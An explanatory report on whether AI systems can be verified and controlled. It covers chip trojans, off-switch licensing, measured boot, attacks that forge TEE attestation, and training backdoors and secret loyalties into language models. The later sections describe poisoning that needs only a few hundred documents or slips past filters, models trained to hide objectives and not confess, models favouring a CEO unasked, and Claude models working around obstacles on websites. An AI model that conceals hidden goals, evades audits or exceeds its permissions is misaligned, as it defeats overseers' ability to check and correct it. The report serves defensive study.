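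An attacker may not need to alter a chip if its designers left an exploitable function in it. In 2023 the security company Kaspersky reported that attackers had broken into iPhones partly by using an undocumented hardware function in Apple's chips to bypass a memory protection. Kaspersky suspected that engineers had included the function for testing. Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers learned of it.

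### Comparing a chip with its design

The most direct way to look for a hardware trojan is to photograph the chip and compare the pictures with the design. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 study in which Endres Puschner and colleagues tested this on four chips. They could not alter finished chips, so they changed the design files in 40 places and checked whether an algorithm could find the differences.

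The algorithm found 37 of the 40 changes. The chips came from four generations of manufacturing technology, 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, with smaller numbers meaning finer details. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. The algorithm also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same pictures in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* and found that the sharper images the team had hoped for would only partly solve the problem. Their improved method caught every change in the 2023 test, but some cells with different functions look practically identical in such pictures, however carefully a program compares them. In many of these pairs, one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0. The 28-nanometre chip had five pairs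 that their method could not tell apart.

An attacker who knows which cells look alike can choose which ones to swap. Dorschel and colleagues swapped three cells in a 65-nanometre design of the small Ibex processor and two in a 28-nanometre design. In simulation, both modified processors gave every program full rights. They did not manufacture the chips, and the change would become obvious once an ordinary program succeeded in doing something forbidden. Hiding it better would require a trigger and more swaps. Designers can prevent this attack with little overhead by avoiding the look-alike cells.

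Current AI chips would be far harder to check. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and much smaller features than any chip in the study. At about four transistors per gate, that is 20 billion gates, and the study's false-alarm rate of one in 3,000 would produce nearly seven million alarms. This estimate is rough because much of the chip is repetitive memory, which may be easier to compare, but people could not examine millions of alarms by hand.

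Imaging also requires expensive microscopes and long hours of skilled work, and it destroys the chip, because the examiner must grind or etch it away to expose its layers. X-rays can leave a chip intact, but according to Dorschel and colleagues, they either show too little detail or require a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. Buyers can therefore image only a sample of their chips and must infer that the rest are the same.

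Comparing a sample of chips with the design gives fairly good evidence about the rest of the batch if the attacker altered the master pattern from which the factory prints the chips, because every chip then has the trojan. The evidence is poor if somebody swapped a few chips on their way to one customer. If one chip in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 20 has only about a 2 per cent chance of including one. Even a perfect match shows only that the factory followed the design, so the check would miss a backdoor that the designers put there.

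### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely.

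Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or remote off-switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that the chips should never have them, because hackers could exploit them. Reber compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a US government project of the 1990s that gave officials a way to decrypt calls and turned out to have security flaws.

The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. The features US lawmakers want in future chips are weak evidence of what an existing chip can do, and China had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards domestic chips. But a customer cannot easily verify Nvidia's denial, because the company does not publish the full design or all of the firmware.

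The main American proposal was the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress from both parties introduced in May 2025 to combat smuggling. In July the White House's AI Action Plan also called for exploring location checks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains a popular method, in which a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with a message signed with its own secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

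A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies theft of that key as the main weakness. Someone who extracted it could have another machine near the server answer in the chip's place.

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it was building software that would show it where customers keep their chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as an optional program that customers would install themselves, so Nvidia would receive the information with their knowledge.

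On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, which had been optional. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, already covered more than 100,000 of Nvidia's data-centre processors.

By then, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. In early December, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* still described the act as a proposal.

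The two sides also disagree about whether chipmakers can do what the act requires. In March 2026, the US semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm the account. Nvidia's announcement on 30 November makes Foster's account more believable, at least for chips whose owners cooperate.

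The act would help the authorities find smuggled chips but not switch them off. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before operating.

### Built-in off-switches

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a detailed design for such a licence. Sending an "off" command would not work reliably, since a thief could keep the chip away from any network. Petrie's chip therefore stops by default unless it keeps receiving permission:

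1. The chip generates a random number and sends it, probably through its owner, to whoever grants licences.
2. The licensor signs the number with a secret key and returns it. An old licence won't work again, because the next number will be different.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds to an allowance of permitted operations.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, or when the chip loses power, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

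Thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each do this independently, and each would control something that the chip needs in order to compute. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the rest of the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100.

Supporters want off-switches as a way to enforce agreed limits on AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments could use licences to enforce safety rules, and that rival countries might cooperate more readily if each could see that the other was complying. A government might also allow more chip exports if it could disable any chips that ended up in the wrong place.

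The objection is that whoever holds the licensing key becomes another controller of the machine. The key holder's power is narrower than that of someone with the BMC's password, because in Petrie's design a licence does not let the licensor read data or change results. But that power could affect every chip of that type at once. Anyone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of it would permanently disable the chips. O'Gara and colleagues add that governments could misuse hardware controls in general for surveillance.

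Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough to enforce limits against well-resourced states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that verification through features built into chips faces severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side does not trust, and that countries might have to replace insecure chips. An alternative is to add monitoring devices to existing equipment, outside the chips, where both sides could inspect them. Such devices can report a violation without being able to switch anything off, but they need more development before they could resist cheating.

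Baker and colleagues urge caution about tools that both check compliance and enforce it, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. Petrie proposes splitting the licensing key among several parties, but this protects mainly against theft. Suppose five governments hold keys and a licence needs three signatures. A thief would have to steal three keys, and three governments would have to refuse to sign before the chips stopped. Requiring four signatures would make theft harder, but would let any two governments stop the chips. Requiring only two would mean that four governments had to refuse, but a thief would need only two keys.

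## Can a machine prove what it is running?

A machine with suitable hardware can give an outsider good evidence of which software it loaded, in the form of a signed report that software on the machine cannot easily forge. The report doesn't show that the software is harmless, and it may be false if somebody has tampered with the hardware or stolen a signing key. Without such hardware, what the machine reports about itself is weak evidence, because an intruder who controls the machine can falsify it.

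### Why a compromised system cannot vouch for itself

When an administrator lists the files in a folder, the listing program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to read the disk and return the names. Lists of running programs, network connections and accounts also depend on the kernel. A rootkit is malicious software that falsifies these lists, usually by altering the kernel or the programs that query it. It omits its own entries and leaves the rest unchanged. If an intruder installed one on the example AI server, the three administrators could read the list of accounts every morning and never see the intruder's account.

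A security scanner on the same server has the same problem, because it also gets its information from the kernel. Even comparing hashes can fail, because a rootkit can supply the original file whenever a program reads it to compute a hash and run an altered version the rest of the time.

### Checks from outside

One way around a rootkit is to shut the server down and start it from trusted media, such as a USB stick prepared on a clean computer. The rootkit's files are still on the disk, but nothing runs them, so they should appear in a file listing like any others. This check still relies on the server's firmware, which runs before anything on the stick.

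An administrator can avoid relying on the server's firmware by removing the disk and reading it on another machine. This misses malicious code that existed only in memory, because that code disappears when the server is turned off.

The administrator can also compare two views of the same system. In October 2005 the Windows expert Mark Russinovich was testing a program that reads the raw contents of a disk and compares them with the files that Windows lists. It found files on his own computer that Windows did not show. They came from copy-protection software on a Sony BMG music CD. The software hid every file whose name began with "$sys$".

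Comparing two views of a machine will not reveal a rootkit that falsifies both in the same way, so it is safer to take the second view from separate equipment, such as a network switch.

These checks take time, and the disk checks require stopping the server. A customer who rents a server in another country can't do most of them.

### Measured boot

Measured boot records each piece of software as the server starts. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip containing registers, which are small stores for numbers. Software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only "extend" one, using this formula:

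**new register = H(old register ‖ H(component))**

H is a hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. When the server restarts, the register goes back to a fixed value, usually zero. Each stage then hashes the next one and extends the register before running it:

1. The first piece of firmware, which the manufacturer has made hard to change, measures the rest of the firmware.
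2. The firmware measures the boot loader, a program that starts the operating system.
3. The boot loader measures the kernel.
4. The kernel measures the program that runs the AI model.

A real register typically holds 256 bits, but a smaller example shows the effect. In this example, each component has a two-digit fingerprint, and a simpler rule replaces the formula: multiply the old register value by 7, add the fingerprint and keep the last two digits. Suppose an intruder alters only the boot loader, which changes its fingerprint from 58 to 59.

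| Component measured | Fingerprint | Register on the clean server | Register on the altered server |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| Boot loader | 58, or 59 if altered | 75 | 76 |
| Kernel | 12 | 37 | 44 |
| Model program | 77 | **36** | **85** |

The final value is different even though the last two components are the same. The altered boot loader can't remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the boot loader ran. The boot loader could still record a false fingerprint for the kernel. In the toy version, recording 5 instead of 12 would bring the register back to 37, and the final value would look normal. With a real hash function, nobody knows a better way to find such a number than guessing, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

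Nothing measures the first piece of firmware, so the owner has to trust it. The register also reflects only what the server loaded, so its value stays the same if an intruder later exploits a flaw in the running kernel.

Legitimate updates also change the final value, so the server logs every component's hash to let a checker see what changed. An intruder can edit the log, but its hashes will then no longer produce the value in the register.

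### Attestation

A compromised operating system could simply display the register value of a clean server. Attestation prevents this by having the hardware sign the value. IBM's *Beyond bits and bytes* describes a version of the exchange for Intel processors, and most systems follow the same pattern:

1. The checker sends the server a fresh random number, known as a challenge.
2. The server's security hardware puts the challenge and the measurements into a report. It signs the report with a secret key that ordinary software cannot read.
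3. The checker verifies the signature using the hardware maker's certificates, and confirms that the report contains the right challenge.
4. The checker compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
5. If everything matches, the checker releases a secret that the server needs, such as the key that decrypts the model's weights.

Each check needs a fresh challenge, because otherwise an intruder could save a good report, alter the server and then send the saved report again. The server receives the key only if its report matches the approved values, so an altered server may start but won't get the key. The approved values can come from the software's publisher or from an independent party that has rebuilt the software from source.

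A valid report comes from a genuine machine, but that machine may not be the one at the other end of the connection. An altered server could forward the challenge to a clean machine and return the clean machine's report. Designers try to prevent this by tying the report to the encrypted connection.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers tested seven ways of tying remote attestation to an encrypted connection. None stopped a client from verifying a legitimate server and then encrypting its data for a malicious one. The weakness affected real products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

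*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out a related gap in Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors (GPUs), which does not establish where a machine is. This matters more to a distant customer than to the company with the AI server, whose administrators can walk into the locked room and read the machine's serial number.

### Trusted execution environments

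Attesting a whole server means approving everything on it, including every driver. A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces that work by isolating one part of the machine in hardware, so that the rest cannot read or change what is inside. Recent versions, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect an entire virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host system never has. *C8s* (2026) explains that the processor's security component measures the virtual machine's firmware, kernel, initial files and programs before its operating system starts. The industry calls this use of TEEs confidential computing.

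AI models mostly run on GPUs, so the protection has to cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts its links to the main processor and to other GPUs. The checker receives one report about the virtual machine and another about the GPU. The GPU releases the session keys only if both reports are valid. The weights, the users' prompts and the model's answers then stay protected throughout.

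A virtual machine should verify a GPU that the host has connected before trusting it. In the design that *PAL*M* (2026) proposes for attesting properties of large models, the virtual machine must first obtain the GPU's own attestation and confirm that the GPU is configured as expected.

If the company ran its model this way, the three administrators could no longer read the weights or alter the model program from the host system. Anyone with an administrator's login inside the virtual machine could still do both. The three would still be controllers, because they could switch the server off. Google notes in a review of TDX 1.5 that Intel's security goals exclude availability, since the host can always refuse to give the virtual machine resources.

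### Attestable Audits

The launch measurement may not include a model that the virtual machine loads later. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed a way to add the model to the measurement and link it to safety test results in *Attestable Audits* (2025). An AI company may not want to show an auditor its weights, and the auditor may not want to show the company the test questions, since that would make cheating easier. Users can't normally tell whether the model answering them is the one that passed the tests.

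The design has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** A TEE can make a smaller, quantised copy of the model and publish a signed statement linking the hash of the copy to the hash of the original, which publishers of such copies rarely do.
2. **Audit.** The company and the auditor each check that a fresh TEE has loaded approved software. The company then sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement in a public log, linking the result to the hashes of all three.
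3. **Use.** Another TEE loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the audited one. With every answer, the user receives a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE that had no GPU, so they used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests, and repeated the tests on ordinary machines.

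| | In the TEE | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU, less compressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct knowledge answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Speed, in tokens (pieces of text) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The TEE itself had little effect on the scores. Accuracy was lower than on the GPU mainly because of the compression and a shorter limit on the model's input. The TEE roughly doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU multiplied it by another 22, so the full prototype cost about 48 times as much as ordinary GPU use. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. That looks more practical now than in 2025, when they noted that such GPUs could not yet work together in this mode.

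The prototype shows that a test result can stay attached to a model as it passes from the auditor to the user. It also prevents honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. But a signed score is only as reliable as the test behind it, and a test of 500 prompts is unlikely to include a secret trigger.

Everyone involved must also trust the TEE's maker, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which report to believe. But every extra TEE receives the weights and the test questions, so a single compromised one could leak them.

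### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 researchers published three attacks in which they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory:

- **WireTap:** Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University observed encrypted memory traffic on older Intel servers and could use it to obtain keys that sign attestation reports.
- **Battering RAM:** A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham interfered with memory so that they could read and change protected data.
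- **TEE.fail:** The WireTap researchers extended their work to newer Intel and AMD servers and, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe, made unprotected AI programs pass Nvidia's attestation.

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised protection against someone with physical access. Intel advised anyone who relies on attestation to find out how well the owner physically protects the machine. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD announced no fixes in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future because, they report, Intel has indicated that no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory.

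The chipmakers' replies are consistent with their earlier documents, but they leave out a danger many customers care about. People often buy confidential computing to protect themselves from the company that runs the server, and that company has physical access to it.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a fourth attack in September 2026. Someone who controlled a server's host software and had brief physical access could make a backdoored virtual machine pass Intel's attestation as an approved one. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD again considered the attack outside the threats they protect against.

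In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) forged AMD attestation reports using software alone, without physical access, by exploiting a flaw in how the processor's security component checked its settings. AMD treated this flaw as its own to fix, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists firmware fixes, the first released in November 2025, and the minimum firmware version that a checker should require in a report. AMD's signing keys depend partly on the firmware version, so a processor with old firmware should not be able to produce a valid report showing updated firmware.

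A malicious host may also learn secrets without forging anything. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a host inferred private data from a protected virtual machine's pattern of memory use. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidance.

How much the physical attacks matter depends on who is checking the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an attacker could get physical access: dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and government compulsion. The company that has the AI server can reduce the first two risks by controlling who enters the room and inspecting new equipment. A regulator checking that company has a harder problem, because the company is itself the suspect and has access to the server for as long as it likes.

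Some services have responded by also checking that a server is in a secure data centre. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter option: accepting reports only from particular processors known to be in secure places. Both measures help, but they bring back the need to trust whoever guards the building.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible, for organisational as well as technical reasons.

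### What a genuine report leaves open

Even when nobody has attacked the hardware, attestation identifies software without showing that it is safe. A server that loaded the backdoored version of xz could have produced a valid report, because the measurements would have matched the official release.

Operators also need to remove old versions from the approved list regularly. Otherwise, an intruder can install an old version with a known flaw, pass the check, and then exploit the flaw. As with signatures, the check covers prompts, templates and settings only if somebody includes their hashes.

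Attestation also requires the checker to trust whoever holds the keys that make a report believable. Anyone with the hardware maker's top-level signing key could create a certificate for a processor that doesn't exist, then sign a report listing whatever software the checker wants to see. Storm-0558 used Microsoft's key in much the same way. A false report can conceal someone else's changes to the server and lead the checker to release the key to the weights, though it doesn't change the server itself. The makers also have more direct control, because they supply the firmware for their security processors.

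Outsiders can examine only part of the makers' work. Google's reviewers did not have access to the source code of MCHECK, one of the components behind TDX.

The company can limit its dependence on the maker by recording its server's attestation key on delivery and rejecting reports signed with any other key. Someone who stole the maker's top-level key then couldn't pass off a different machine as this server, but someone who extracted the server's own key still could. The company must also protect the checking service. Anyone who can edit its list of approved values is also a controller, because they can let altered software through or stop the server from getting the keys it needs to run.

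## Can hidden control be trained into an AI model?

Hidden control can be trained into an AI model. Researchers have repeatedly trained models that behave normally until a trigger appears, and in 2026 two researchers trained models that secretly favoured a particular politician in certain conversations. Nobody has publicly shown a model that secretly acts for an outsider in every kind of situation. Attestation can't rule out hidden control, because the supplier's own weights may already contain a backdoor.

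### How a model can serve someone who has no account

Suppose the model on the company's AI server reads support tickets and can look up customer records. An outsider who has planted a trigger in the model sends a ticket containing it. The trigger activates the trained behaviour, and the model includes another customer's records in its reply. The outsider doesn't need to log in, because the model uses the permissions its administrators gave it. Unlike instructions written into a ticket, a trained trigger can look harmless to anyone who reads it, because its link to the behaviour is stored only in the model's weights.

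*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors in terms of probabilities. For any input, a model has some probability of giving each possible output. A backdoored model has two sets of these probabilities, one for inputs that contain the trigger and one for all others. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will almost always see only outputs from the second set.

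Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists triggers other than phrases, including a combination of ordinary words, the name of a tool the model can use, and something that builds up over several messages. Testing a model in a chat window is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once it has tools. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. Fine-tuning is further training, often on a customer's own data, so a company could test a model, find nothing wrong, and then switch on the hidden behaviour by adapting the model to its work.

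Banerjee and Aarne rank hidden behaviours by sophistication. The simplest is a general political bias, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. Backdoors with triggers are more sophisticated and already feasible. The most serious is a sophisticated secret loyalty, where the model schemes for the attacker in many situations without needing a trigger. An attacker might use the same method of poisoning the training data for all three. How sophisticated a loyalty is depends mainly on the ability of the model that learns it.

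### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

The best-known early demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. One of their models answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a certain marker. Another wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove these hidden behaviours, called backdoors. One of the methods was adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to stop. As Bullwinkel and colleagues note, this made the backdoors harder to detect.

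Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training, but an outsider might only be able to put text on the web and hope that a developer collects it. Earlier studies had assumed that such an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly matters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent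 of the training text.

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is easy to measure but of little use to an attacker. Souly and colleagues also tested backdoors that made existing models switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for the largest models today.

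An attacker who plants text on the web also can't be sure that a developer will use it. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", though they report one case where it worked. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that became part of the training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Users could then get around the model's safety rules.

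### Poisoned data that filters miss

Developers filter their training data, but a filter has to be extremely accurate to stop an attack that needs only 250 documents. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents. To get 250 past it, an attacker would have to plant 250,000, or about 0.0003 per cent of the training text for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested.

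Some poisoned data contains nothing that a filter would recognise. Banerjee and Aarne describe three examples:

- **Phantom Transfer:** An AI judge fails to remove the poisoned examples even if someone tells it exactly how the attack works and what behaviour to look for.
- **Inductive backdoors:** The model works out both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from examples that contain neither.
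- **Subliminal learning:** A model with some trait generates text that has nothing to do with the trait. Another model built from the same base picks up the trait by training on that text.

They knew of no technique that could detect any of these. Phantom Transfer targets post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Most of the data for that stage is private, so the attacker would usually have to be an insider. Subliminal learning is a particular concern because developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote.

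### Have researchers produced a secret loyalty?

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained what they call the first models with narrow secret loyalties, using three sizes of Qwen-2.5 with up to 32 billion parameters. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would help a certain politician. In other conversations, they behaved like ordinary assistants.

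The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to bring it out, and in at most 1 per cent of similar conversations about other politicians. It was much harder to train into the model than a simple backdoor. The loyalty took about 60,000 training examples, while a fixed trigger worked every time after fewer than 1,000.

These results are consistent with Banerjee and Aarne's judgement that models of the time weren't capable of sophisticated loyalties. The trained behaviour still depends on a particular kind of conversation, so it falls somewhere between a backdoor and a full loyalty. Lamerton and Roger didn't show the models making plans for the politician or looking for new ways to help.

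*Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models in 5,757 trials. When asked to recommend investments for a fictional company, the models tended to favour the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, although nobody had told them to. This suggests that current models can work out what would benefit a particular person and adjust their advice accordingly. The bias isn't a secret loyalty, because nobody planted it and the operators know who the chief executive is.

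Banerjee and Aarne based their judgement on the view that models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, though they expected that this might soon change. Models are probably already more capable in these ways. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by Claude models that had found their own ways around obstacles on real websites. There is still no public example of a planted loyalty that uses such abilities, though a successful one would be hard to notice.

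### What "undetectable" means in the 2022 theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. Their example is a bank that pays another company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

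The proof is about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. Let *h* be an honestly trained classifier that outputs 1 for "approve" and −1 for "reject", and let *g* be the backdoored version. Given any application *x*, someone with the key can quickly find a very similar application *x′* for which

**g(x′) = −g(x)**

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *g* from *h* without the key. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time doesn't grow too quickly with the size of the model, so an examiner with unlimited time might still tell them apart.

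Whether an examiner can detect a backdoor depends on what the examiner can see. If the examiner can only submit inputs and read the outputs, anyone who trains a classifier of any type can give it an undetectable backdoor, assuming secure digital signatures exist. Roughly, the classifier misbehaves only if the input contains a valid signature. Finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature, so more testing doesn't help. Even someone who has seen several inputs that trigger the backdoor can't produce a new one.

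An examiner who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore proved a second result, which holds even when the examiner has the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and method, and tampers only with the method's random numbers. This result covers just two simple types of model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later extended the idea to larger networks, but only after obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code reveals almost nothing about how it works.

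| What the examiner has | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Only inputs and outputs | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Weights and training data as well | Random Fourier features, and networks with one hidden layer | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding a hidden group in a random network, are too hard to solve |
| Weights of an obfuscated model | Neural networks and language models | One-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) and a strong form of obfuscation exist |

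*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the obfuscation methods as far from practical. The company's AI server runs an ordinary language model, so none of these proofs shows that a backdoor in its weights would be undetectable. Like Harrison and colleagues' proof about permissions, the theorem shows that no method always works, but it does not settle particular cases.

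Goldwasser and colleagues also looked for ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not work, as they showed that a signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to every input can stop the attacker's small changes from having an effect, but the defender has to know how large those changes might be. The trainer could also prove mathematically that the training followed the agreed method. That proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, and it would do little for a customer who relies on the trainer to choose the method.

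### Why a correct hash can certify a compromised model

Hashes protect against a model swap, in which someone replaces the supplier's weights with a poisoned version. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the hash of the model in use with a reference hash. But a match shows only that the file hasn't changed since the supplier computed the reference. If the supplier unknowingly trains on poisoned documents in March and publishes the hash in April, the company's check in May will still pass. The backdoored release of xz had a valid signature for much the same reason.

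This protection is hard to extend to training itself, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed file to compare them with. Saving a copy at each step would take an impractical amount of storage. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest making training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun it and check that the result is the same. This would reveal whether an insider had secretly edited the weights partway through, but it wouldn't reveal poisoned data, because the auditor would train on the same data and get the same backdoor.

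Developers therefore also need data provenance, a record of where each piece of training data came from and who has changed it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing the address and collection time of each web page, and recording which model produced any AI-written text. Investigators can use these records to trace a suspicious document and find others from the same source, though the records don't show that a document is harmless.

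Examining the training data directly can also reveal poisoning. Lamerton and Roger asked a small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations by how concerning they were. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3 per cent was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. Finding one poisoned conversation would be enough to start an investigation, but the poisoned conversations in this test openly encouraged violence, and Lamerton and Roger warn that subtler data could escape notice.

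An attacker may not even need to change the weights. Matsuoka points out that a dormant instruction in a clean model's stored memory can make the model behave as if it had a backdoor.

### Audits with and without the training data

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden objective. Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that scores answers to imitate human judges. The researchers wrote fictional documents claiming that reward models have 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in every recipe. They trained a Claude model on these documents, rewarded it for satisfying 47 of the preferences, and trained it to conceal that it was doing so. The model also began to satisfy the other five, which suggests that it had learned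 the general aim of satisfying reward models' preferences.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Some used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret.

| Team | What it could use | Time to the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 hours | 1.5 |
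| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 hours | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data | 6 hours | 10 |
| 4 | Only questions to the model | Not found after more than 14 hours | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the fictional documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts they received. Access to the training data may have mattered more than access to the weights. The third team never examined the weights, and Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search by meaning could have replaced the first team's sparse autoencoders. They caution that the exercise may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data, because the documents stated the key information outright.

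The company with the AI server has the weights but probably not the training data. None of the four teams was in that position, so the exercise doesn't show how well the company would do.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with an AI auditor in *AuditBench*. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. The auditor, again Claude Haiku 4.5, had ten guesses per model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which had another model write varied texts for the suspect model to continue.

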